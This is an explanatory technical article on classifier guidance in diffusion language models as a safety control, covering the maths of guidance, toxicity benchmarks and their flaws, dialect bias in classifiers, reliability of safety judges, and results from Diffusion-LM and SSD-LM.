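# Classifier guidance as a safety control in diffusion language models

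## How diffusion language models write, and what guidance adds

A diffusion language model produces text by starting from noise and removing it over many small steps until text remains. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from left to right and do not revise what they have written. Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model while it writes. A separate and usually much smaller model, the classifier, scores each unfinished draft for some attribute, such as freedom from insults, and that score alters the next step. The diffusion model's weights do not change. Researchers developed the method for images and began applying it to text in 2022. Some now propose it, or closely related methods, as a safety control, because a developer who wants a model to avoid something new would have to replace only the classifier.

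### From left to right

Take a sentence of five tokens: *The cook was late.* The full stop counts as one. An autoregressive model gives a sentence $w$ of $n$ tokens the probability

$$p(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write, a program runs the network on the text so far, draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats. After *The cook was*, the network might put 60% on *late* and 40% on *stupid*. (The numbers are invented; they come back below.) One random draw decides, and whichever word comes out stays. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, point to this as a handicap of earlier steering methods: a model that only moves left to right cannot go back and repair a mistake.

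### From noise to text

To build a diffusion language model, developers corrupt clean sentences by a known amount and train a network to predict the clean sentences from the corrupted ones. To generate text, the program starts from pure noise and runs a series of denoising steps. In each step, the network predicts the clean text, and the program moves the draft part of the way toward that prediction.

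In continuous diffusion the draft consists of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, so with vectors of 16 numbers, the smaller of the sizes that Li and colleagues used, the sentence about the cook becomes 80 numbers. Corruption adds Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, a little at a time:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right).$$

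Each step shrinks the vectors slightly and adds fresh noise of variance $\beta_t$, until after $T$ steps nothing of the sentence remains. The program writes by drawing 80 random numbers and denoising them. Early on, the fourth vector isn't near any word. Later it moves into a region of words for a cook's failings, and by the end it should match the vector for *late*, so the program rounds it to that word.

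In practice, the vectors often fail to settle on a single word. Li and colleagues found this problem in their model and added "clamping", which replaces the network's prediction with the nearest word vectors at every step. In *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma Team (2026) still count this as a basic weakness of the continuous approach. They argue that real words occupy a tiny fraction of the vector space, so a draft can drift into empty regions and turn into nonsense when its vectors are rounded to words.

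Masked diffusion does without the vectors as a medium for noise. It works on the tokens themselves, and noise means replacing a token with a mask symbol, written □ here. At time $t$ each token is still in place with probability $\alpha_t$ and is otherwise a □, independently of its neighbours:

$$x_t = \begin{cases} x_0 & \text{with probability } \alpha_t \\ \square & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha_t \end{cases}$$

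The schedule $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=1$. On the simplest schedule, $\alpha_t = 1-t$, the example sentence keeps three of its five tokens on average at $t=0.4$, and might look like *The □ was □ .*

Writing starts from five masks. The network predicts a probability distribution for every masked position at once. In the formulation that Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, use, a step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ fills each □ from the network's prediction with probability

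$$\frac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

and leaves it masked otherwise. With five equal steps the chance is 1/5, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1, so one token appears per step on average. A run might go from *□ □ □ □ □* to *□ □ was □ □*, then *□ □ was □ .*, then *The □ was □ .*, then *The cook was □ .*, and only then choose between *late* and *stupid*.

In that basic form a filled position never changes again, which weakens the popular comparison of diffusion to an editor who keeps revising a page. LLaDA and Dream, two widely used open models, use confidence-based samplers that re-mask uncertain predictions. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens from the vocabulary as noise instead of masks. Its sampler, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes it, keeps high-confidence predictions and replaces the others with new random tokens,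 so the same position can change many times.

All these token-based models can produce mismatched words because the sampler draws each position within a step independently. If *The cook was late* and *The soup was cold* are both plausible, a step that fills in the noun and the adjective together can produce *The soup was late*. The DiffusionGemma Team acknowledge such local conflicts and use additional mechanisms to reduce them.

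*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion language models now write in blocks, mostly of 4 to 32 tokens, rather than denoising a whole answer together; DiffusionGemma's blocks have 256. The model denoises every position in a block in parallel. It writes the blocks from left to right, and each finished block becomes fixed context for the next. A classifier can therefore only alter the block in progress. If an insult becomes recognisable two blocks later, the classifier can't change the earlier words, just as it couldn't in an autoregressive model.

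Models that generate text in small blocks also take less compute to train. Earlier work had estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood, and Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check the figure. By the earlier measure, their full-sequence model needed 17.8 times the compute. Scoring it in the order it actually fills in tokens lowered that to 12.8. Blocks of 32 tokens and a more efficient architecture lowered it to 7.8, and blocks of 4 lowered it to 3.0. Much of the saving therefore comes from making diffusion more like left-to-right writing, which leaves less room for the revision that makes guidance attractive.

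### Where the models stand in 2026

The best diffusion language models are now close to small autoregressive ones, and their makers seldom compare them with anything larger. Among open models, LLaDA, a masked model trained from scratch, trailed the autoregressive Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, according to its successor's paper, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). The successor beats both LLaDA and Dream on average. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the family to 100 billion parameters, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter version "approaches Qwen3" on several benchmarks. DiffusionGemma allows the cleanest comparison because Google made it by fine-tuning the autoregressive Gemma 4. On NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* page, it scores 77.6% against Gemma's 82.6% on MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 69.1% against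 88.3% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Its advantage is speed, at about 1,500 tokens a second on a single H100 chip. Google's earlier experiment, Gemini Diffusion, had matched Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. The start-up Inception makes the boldest claim, that its commercial model Mercury 3 gets better results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on agentic tasks at four to eight times the speed. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* notes that these figures are the company's own.

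### Guidance as Bayes' rule

Suppose a developer wants text $x$ with an attribute $c$, say "not toxic". The language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of the text. A classifier supplies $p(c \mid x)$, an estimate of the probability that a given text has the attribute. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} \ \propto\ p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

The denominator is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect comparisons between texts. The first factor is higher for fluent text, and the second is higher for text with the attribute. Forming the product doesn't require retraining the language model.

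In the cook example, the model gave *late* a probability of 60% and *stupid* 40%. Suppose the classifier rates the sentence with *late* 0.95 for being non-toxic and the one with *stupid* 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its rating gives 0.57 and 0.08. After rescaling these to sum to one, *stupid* has a probability of about 12%.

A developer who finds 12% too high can raise the classifier's factor to a power, the guidance scale $\gamma$:

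$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) \ \propto\ p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ there is no guidance, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula is Bayes' rule. The insult's probability falls to about 3% at $\gamma = 2$ and roughly 0.1% at $\gamma = 4$. Scales above 1 exaggerate the classifier's effect beyond what Bayes' rule prescribes, so texts that the classifier scores highly become more probable whether or not they read well. Guidance also changes the relative probability of two texts only if the classifier scores them differently. If it had scored both sentences 0.95, *stupid* would have kept its 40% at every setting.

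A diffusion model never has the finished text in hand while it writes, so the rule has to apply at each denoising step. For continuous diffusion, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the numbers raises a quantity fastest) gives

$$\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_\gamma(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \gamma\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p(c \mid x_{t-1}).$$

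The first term pulls the draft toward fluent text and the second toward text with the attribute. Li and colleagues instead put the weight on the fluency term, multiplying it by a number $\lambda$, which gives the same balance as setting $\gamma = 1/\lambda$.

The formula's last term requires a classifier score on $x_{t-1}$, a draft that may still be mostly noise. A classifier trained on finished sentences may not score such drafts accurately, so Li and colleagues trained theirs on the noisy vectors. In masked diffusion, the product $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^\gamma$ still makes sense, but the gradient does not carry over directly because tokens are discrete, and there are no small steps between *stupid* and *late*.

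Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced classifier guidance for image diffusion in 2021. At each denoising step, they used the gradient of an image classifier to push the picture toward a chosen class. Plug and Play Language Models (2020) had already used a similar method for text, with a classifier's gradient adjusting the internal activations of a frozen autoregressive model before each new token.

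Classifier-free guidance gets its push without a second model. The program runs the diffusion model twice on the same draft, once with a condition (a label, or an instruction to be polite) and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log p_\gamma(x \mid c) = \log p(x) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)\bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

By Bayes' rule the bracket equals $\log p(c \mid x)$ up to a constant, so the arithmetic is the same as in classifier guidance, with the model acting as its own classifier. The condition helps only if the model has been trained to respond to it. Yusuf and colleagues object to using conditional models for safety because data with safe and unsafe labels are expensive to acquire and the approach adapts poorly when safety requirements change.

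### The safety claim, and two jobs it may cover

Guidance is interesting as a safety control because it might let a developer change what a frozen model avoids by swapping a small classifier. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model for every new requirement is expensive and does not let a developer combine requirements freely, whereas the log-scores of several classifiers can simply be added. They give the example of text that is both positive in sentiment and non-toxic, but their experiments instead controlled properties such as sentence structure, length and the facts in a restaurant review, on a model of 80 million parameters. Yusuf and colleagues add the practical argument that developers increasingly share large models as frozen checkpoints. Their method steers away from a collection of example texts, called a negation set, instead of following a classifier, but they want a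 replaceable component for the same reasons.

Whether the claim holds depends on what the classifier is used for. One use is to prevent accidents, such as when a user asks for a story or a restaurant review and the model, having learned from the internet, occasionally produces an insult that nobody requested. The average rate of toxic outputs is a fair measure for this use. If guidance cuts that rate from 4% to 0.4% and the text still reads well, it has prevented nine in ten accidents.

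The other job is to resist a user who wants harmful text. At the same 0.4% rate, a user who makes a thousand independent tries has about a 98% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by looking for prompts on which the control fails. Yusuf and colleagues list toxic output and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) as separate risks and test them separately. They also cite recent attacks that exploit parallel denoising, and warn that a diffusion model's speed lets a successful attacker collect harmful text faster.

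The two jobs also need different classifiers. Accidental toxicity is mostly visible in the wording, as slurs and abuse, which a small classifier can learn to recognise. But instructions for making a poison can be polite, so a classifier trained on insults would rate them as clean. Raising the guidance scale would then make no difference, as with the two sentences rated 0.95.

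## Choosing what to steer away from, and the classifier that detects it

### Rude wording and harmful advice

Most research on steering language models away from bad text has aimed at toxicity. The usual definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Harmful content is something else, namely text that helps someone do damage, whatever its tone. Suppose a user asks how to get into his sister's diary, and a model might give either of these replies:

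- *Your sister's diary is none of your business, you nosy idiot.*
- *Of course! A bent paperclip will open the lock, and she need never know.*

The first reply is rude but protects the sister, while the second is friendly but helps with the break-in. A toxicity classifier should score the first high and the second near zero, so steering with it would push the model toward the second. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the labels record how a comment comes across to readers, not what someone could do with it.

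Existing detectors for harmful content include Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are "guard models", language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The commonly tested versions have 8 and 9 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the diffusion model that Li and colleagues steered. The user of a guard model supplies the definition of harm as a written policy (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). A developer can therefore, in principle, change what the model detects by editing the policy, though the edit may have less effect than intended. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific models with new context and altered definitions of safety. The models could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or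 definition departed from their training.

People also disagree about what is toxic, but a single global classifier applies the same standard to everyone. In a bachelor's thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) steered a frozen language model with a separate weight for each of six kinds of toxicity, and set the weights for each user. This cut the error in matching users' preferences by 15 to 21%.

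### The standard test and what its numbers hide

The standard test for accidental toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from 100,000 sentences of English web text. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and cut every sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective gives every continuation a score $s$ between 0 and 1. With $N$ prompts, the two headline numbers are

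$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le 25} s(x_{ij}), \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s(x_{ij}) \ge 0.5\right].$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of each prompt's worst continuation, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), the gradient method from 2020, reduced these to 0.32 and 17%.

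A toxicity probability of 48% can arise when much less than half of the output is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce it, since $1 - 0.974^{25} \approx 0.48$. The maximum toxicity also grows with the number of continuations sampled. Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten per prompt for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, and this may make PPLM's results look slightly better.

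Expected maximum toxicity looks like a measure of severity, and it isn't one. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out, a text at 0.7 is no nastier than a text at 0.5; the classifier is only more certain about it. Even that certainty needs care. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's reference set was half toxic and half not, which is nothing like the output of a real model. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference. If only 4% of a model's texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 27%:

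$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.96} \approx 0.27.$$

If steering cuts the toxic share to 0.4%, text with the same score has about a 3.5% chance of being toxic. So as steering improves, a larger share of the remaining alarms is false.

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to rate continuations from detoxified models. The raters did find the continuations less toxic, but after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. Below some level, lowering the automatic score further may achieve nothing, and a reported drop from 0.02 to 0.01 probably doesn't show much.

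Fluency has its own number, perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{ref}}(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a separate reference model. Lower is better only up to a point, because a text that repeats one phrase is very predictable. Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, therefore also compare a model's perplexity with that of human writing. In their test, human continuations had a perplexity of 17.75, and the largest GPT-2 model "beat" them with 10.33.

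Diversity measures detect repetition by calculating the share of words, word pairs or word triples in the output that are distinct, but nonsense can also score high. When Han and colleagues compared methods of sentiment control, the autoregressive method GeDi had the highest share of distinct words, 71%, but its perplexity was 107, compared with 23 for their own model. Using perplexity and diversity together catches both repetition and nonsense, but neither measures whether a continuation is relevant to its prompt.

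The short samples also add noise. Welbl and colleagues note that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that a hard cut-off can cut a harmless word down to a swear word. Perspective is also being used outside its training domain, since Jigsaw trained it on forum comments. The test's creators checked 100 human web texts and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts but only 80% of GPT-2's.

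### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration.

Comparisons across years were unreliable even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. A guidance method from 2024 can therefore look safer than one from 2021 only because the later version of Perspective labels fewer texts as toxic. Hartmann's team have archived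 scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but the archive can't be used to score new text.

No single classifier has replaced Perspective. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance video games, used Perspective alongside OpenAI's moderation service and general chatbots such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Detoxify is the most used open alternative, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's own competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's service is free, but the model behind its name can change, much as Perspective's did. Hartmann and colleagues advise using human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. Open weights are almost necessary for guidance anyway, because a developer can't take the gradient of a classifier available only through a web service.

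### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

Toxicity classifiers make some systematic mistakes. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews later cases. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, and one widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The open classifiers have the same problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, an open model from Detoxify's developer Unitary, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

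*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traces the errors to two sources in the training data. Annotators often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Words that name minorities also appear disproportionately in comments labeled toxic, because so much real abuse targets those groups.

An error by such a classifier affects only one comment when the classifier is used as a filter, but the guidance scale amplifies the error when the classifier steers a model. In African American English, *The cook be late* means that the cook is habitually late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives this sentence a 0.70 probability of being non-toxic and its standard English equivalent 0.95. If both sentences are equally likely without guidance, guidance at $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the odds of the dialect sentence by 0.70/0.95, or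 about 0.74. At $\gamma = 4$ the factor is 0.29, and at $\gamma = 10$ it is below 0.05. At a high enough scale, the model would hardly ever write the dialect, even though nobody asked it to avoid it.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-2 by applying several detoxification methods and comparing perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM, the method most like classifier guidance, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also varied the steering strength with GeDi. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets without steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers who compared continuations found that the steered models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

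Filtering the training data does similar damage. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on heavily filtered text, and 30.2% of its continuations that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word *gay*. Perspective also scored the model's continuations of African American English prompts as toxic more often than its continuations of White-aligned prompts, although human raters found both sets about equally toxic.

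These are old, autoregressive models, but the cause lies in the classifier, so a diffusion model steered by the same classifier should have the same problem. The nearest direct evidence comes from image generation. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters and diffusion steering on prompts in five English dialects and found that these safety components reacted to features of dialect rather than to what the prompt described. Dialect had little effect on the image generator itself. Misspelled standard English did not produce the same effect, so unusual text alone does not explain the filters' errors. One filter flagged harmless dialect prompts too often, while OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones.

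### How far to trust a safety judge

For harmful content, researchers usually replace the toxicity score with a safety judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of hostile prompts that produce an answer the judge labels harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four such judges on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. They then had another model rewrite the answers in different styles, such as a news report or a story, and had people label the new versions. The new labels almost perfectly matched the old ones.

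| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Harmful answers missed after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

Each figure rests on 50 answers, so two percentage points are a single answer. The large gaps still matter. If a share $h$ of a model's answers is truly harmful, and a judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and flags a share $f$ of safe ones, it reports a rate of

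$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f.$$

If 40% of the answers were truly harmful and these error rates carried over, ShieldGemma would label 26% of the answers harmful and HarmBench's judge 48%. Attack success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hardly comparable.

Style is an even more awkward problem for guidance, because guidance changes style. If guidance only made the answers more like stories and left just as many of them harmful, the share that HarmBench's judge labels harmful would still fall from 48% to 34%, because on stories the judge misses more harm and raises fewer false alarms (14%). The experimenter would then record a false safety gain. Hand-labelling a sample of guided and unguided answers would expose the error. Deliberate tricks can fool some judges completely.

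### Why the guiding classifier must not be the judge

Guidance favors any output the classifier scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Suppose the model completes *The cook was* with *late* at 50%, *stupid* at 30% and *useless* at 20%, and the classifier has never learned that *useless* is an insult. It gives *late* and *useless* a non-toxicity score of 0.95, and *stupid* a score of 0.2. At $\gamma = 4$, *stupid* falls to about 0.1% and *useless* rises to 29%. Measured by the guiding classifier, insults drop from 30% to about 0.1%, but a human reader would count a drop from 50% to 29%.

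The guiding classifier can't reveal the insults that remain, because they are the ones it doesn't detect. A second classifier, used only to evaluate the output, might detect them if it makes different mistakes. When Han and colleagues guided SSD-LM toward a chosen sentiment, the guiding classifier classified 99.0% of the texts as having that sentiment, while an independent classifier put the figure at 94.1%.

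A sound test of a steering method needs a second classifier, trained on labels from a different source, and some human readers. Two classifiers that learned from the same kind of labels will probably overrate the same sentences, even if they are separate programs. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers labelled training data with Perspective, built a steering method such as DExperts from those labels, and then graded the result with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid such a loop by filtering with their own classifier and scoring with Perspective, but they trained their classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective.

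### Scoring a half-finished text

A guiding classifier in a diffusion model has to score unfinished drafts. In principle the correct score for a draft $x_t$ is the average over all the clean texts $x_0$ it might become:

$$p(c \mid x_t) = \sum_{x_0} p(x_0 \mid x_t)\, p(c \mid x_0).$$

The model completes the draft *The cook was □ .* from the first section with *late* 60% of the time and *stupid* 40% of the time. If the completed sentences are rated 0.95 and 0.2 respectively, the draft should score $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. Near the start of generation, there are too many possible endings to list, so developers have to approximate this score.

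One approach is to train the classifier on noisy drafts, as Li and colleagues did. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) use a recent version of this approach for STAR-LDM, the system in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*. STAR-LDM uses diffusion to generate a plan, which is a vector that represents the meaning of the coming text. An autoregressive model then turns the plan into words. To train the classifier, they take plans with known labels, add random amounts of noise, and give the classifier both the noisy plan and the noise level. A small network is enough, and it adds almost no computing time. In theory, this training aims at the correct average.

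A classifier trained on noisy drafts works only on the kind of draft it was trained on. A different diffusion model, with other vectors or another kind of noise, needs a new classifier and labelled examples to train it on. Han and colleagues object that such retraining can be expensive, and impossible where the labelled data are private. Retraining is manageable for a small toxicity classifier, but retraining an 8-billion-parameter guard model on noisy drafts would give up most of the convenience that makes guidance attractive. Training also cannot restore information that the noise has removed, so on a draft of pure noise even the best possible classifier can only output the average for all texts.

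Developers can avoid noisy training by using the diffusion model's own prediction of the clean text, which it makes at every step anyway. The classifier scores that prediction, $\hat{x}_0$, instead of the draft:

$$p(c \mid x_t) \approx p(c \mid \hat{x}_0(x_t)).$$

*Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) steered sentence-level plans this way with logistic regression, a very simple classifier, trained only on clean examples. This method can misjudge a draft because it scores one prediction instead of the many texts the draft could become. In the cook example, if the prediction is the most likely word, *late*, the classifier returns 0.95 instead of 0.65, and the score no longer reflects the 40% risk of an insult. In continuous diffusion, the prediction is an average of the possible clean vectors, and the average of *late* and *stupid* may lie near neither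 word. The error is largest early on, when the draft could still become almost anything. Sampling several texts around the prediction and averaging their scores reduces the error but requires more classifier calls. The gradient also has to pass back through the diffusion model to reach the draft, which makes each step slower.

SSD-LM, by Han and colleagues, can use an existing text classifier without retraining it. At each position, the model predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A text classifier normally begins by looking up a vector for each token. Here it receives an average of those vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so a position that is 60% *late* and 40% *stupid* enters as 0.6 times the first vector plus 0.4 times the second. The developer can download a classifier and attach it, provided that it splits text into the same tokens as the diffusion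 model, which rules out many classifiers. The classifier was also trained only on real tokens, whereas early in generation every position is a blend of many, so its scores at that stage may mean little.

Separate probabilities for each position also don't show which words belong together, which is the weakness behind *The soup was late*. Suppose the model is undecided between two harmless sentences, *Open your own diary* and *Return your sister's diary*. The classifier receives a blend of *open* and *return* at one position and of *own* and *sister's* at another, which is equally consistent with *Open your sister's diary*. This matters less for rudeness, since a slur is usually offensive on its own, than for harmful advice, which depends on the combination of words.

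## Guiding continuous diffusion with classifier gradients

A classifier can guide generation only if a program uses its score to change the draft. Two systems from 2022 do this for continuous diffusion. Diffusion-LM changes the word vectors in the draft, while SSD-LM changes the word probabilities that the model predicts. Both are now outdated as language models, but their update rules are still useful for understanding how a classifier's influence arises and what weakens it.

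### Diffusion-LM: from words to vectors and back

Li and colleagues trained Diffusion-LM separately on two small collections, 50,000 restaurant reviews and 98,000 five-sentence stories. Each word has a vector of 16 numbers in the review model and 128 in the story model. They tried random vectors and ready-made ones from earlier research, but got better text when the model learned its own vectors during training. Apart from a term for the last step, the training loss for a sentence $w$ is

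$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert f_\theta(x_t,t)-x_0\rVert^2-\log p_\theta(w\mid x_0),$$

averaged over random noise. Here $f_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's prediction of the clean vectors $x_0$, so the sum penalises poor denoising. The other term penalises vectors that don't lead back to the right words. Without it, training could give every word the same vector, which would make denoising trivially easy and the text unreadable.

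To turn vectors into words, the program picks the most probable word at each position. Li and colleagues traced the vectors' failure to settle on single words to a training objective that put too little weight on the clean vectors, so they made the network predict $x_0$ at every step, as in the loss above. Their clamping trick then computes the next draft as

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;\mathrm{Clamp}\bigl(f_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

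where Clamp swaps each predicted vector for that of the nearest word, $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha$ sets how much of the prediction goes into the draft.

### One guided step

Li and colleagues trained the model with 2,000 denoising steps and cut these to 200 for guided restaurant reviews. Each guided step works as follows:

1. The program takes an ordinary denoising step from $x_t$ and gets a new draft $x_{t-1}$.
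2. A classifier that has learned from noisy vectors scores the draft, and the program computes the gradient of
$$\lambda\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)+\log p(c\mid x_{t-1}).$$
3. Adagrad, a standard optimisation method, changes the draft in the direction of the gradient. The program scores and changes the draft three times in all.
4. The changed draft goes into the next denoising step. After the last step, the program rounds the vectors to words.

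Image generators usually make one gradient update per step and leave out the fluency term ($\lambda$). Li and colleagues found that text needed it to read well, and that extra updates improved control.

A single number from the draft shows how the two terms balance. Suppose, with invented values, that the model expects this number to be 0.50 with a variance of 0.01, and that the classifier's log-score rises by 2 for each unit the number increases. The pull toward 0.50 grows with distance, and the two pulls cancel at a distance of

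$$\frac{2\times 0.01}{\lambda}=\frac{0.02}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, guidance shifts the number by 0.02. With $\lambda=0.01$, which Li and colleagues used to control the content of reviews, the pulls cancel only at a distance of 2, or 20 standard deviations. The draft can't move that far in one step, because each Adagrad update moves a number by at most the learning rate, so three updates at their learning rate of 0.1 move it by at most 0.3. Late in the run the variance is much smaller, so the fluency term pulls much harder. At a variance of 0.0001, the pulls cancel at a distance of 0.02 even with $\lambda=0.01$.

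Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 down to 0.0005. These correspond to guidance scales $\gamma=1/\lambda$ from 10 to 2,000, whereas Bayes' rule gives a scale of 1. They also varied the learning rate between tasks. A developer who swaps in a new classifier therefore has to tune these settings again, so the method is not entirely plug-and-play.

### What Diffusion-LM could control

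Li and colleagues compared their method with PPLM and with FUDGE, an autoregressive method that reweights each possible next token by a classifier's estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet the requirement. Both steered a model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model for each task as a reference. For each task, they drew 200 targets and generated 50 texts per target. The table gives the success rate in percent and, in brackets, a fluency score from another GPT-2 model, where lower is better.

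| Requirement | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic content (mention a given fact, such as Japanese food) | 9.9 (5.32) | 69.9 (2.83) | 81.2 (2.55) | 89.9 (1.78) |
| Parts of speech (follow a given sequence) | – | 27.0 (7.96) | 90.0 (5.16) | 93.0 (3.31) |
| Syntax tree (match a whole parse) | – | 17.9 (3.39) | 86.0 (3.71) | 76.4 (3.24) |
| Syntax span (put a given phrase type in a given place) | – | 54.2 (4.03) | 93.8 (2.53) | 54.4 (2.19) |
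| Length (within two words) | – | 46.9 (3.11) | 99.9 (2.16) | 100.0 (1.83) |

PPLM's classifier has no information about word positions, so PPLM could be used only for the first task. Diffusion-LM needs no classifier to control length or to perform a sixth task, writing the missing middle sentence of a story. Human raters found no significant difference between its results on the sixth task and those of an autoregressive model built for that task.

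Diffusion-LM's lead over FUDGE is largest when the requirement concerns the structure of the whole sentence. Once FUDGE makes an early mistake, its classifier gives every continuation a low score. Diffusion-LM can adjust the rest of the sentence to compensate. In one example, it wrote "family friendly Indian food", which was one word too long for the target tree, and dropped a conjunction so that the rest still fitted.

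None of the six tasks was a safety task. The nearest is probably semantic content, which depends on particular words, much as rudeness does. On that task, Diffusion-LM leads FUDGE by 11 points, compared with 68 on syntax trees. PPLM's score of 9.9% is also weak evidence of how well it would control toxicity, because toxicity is a broad attribute, and Li and colleagues suspect that PPLM handles broad attributes better than precise demands such as mentioning Starbucks.

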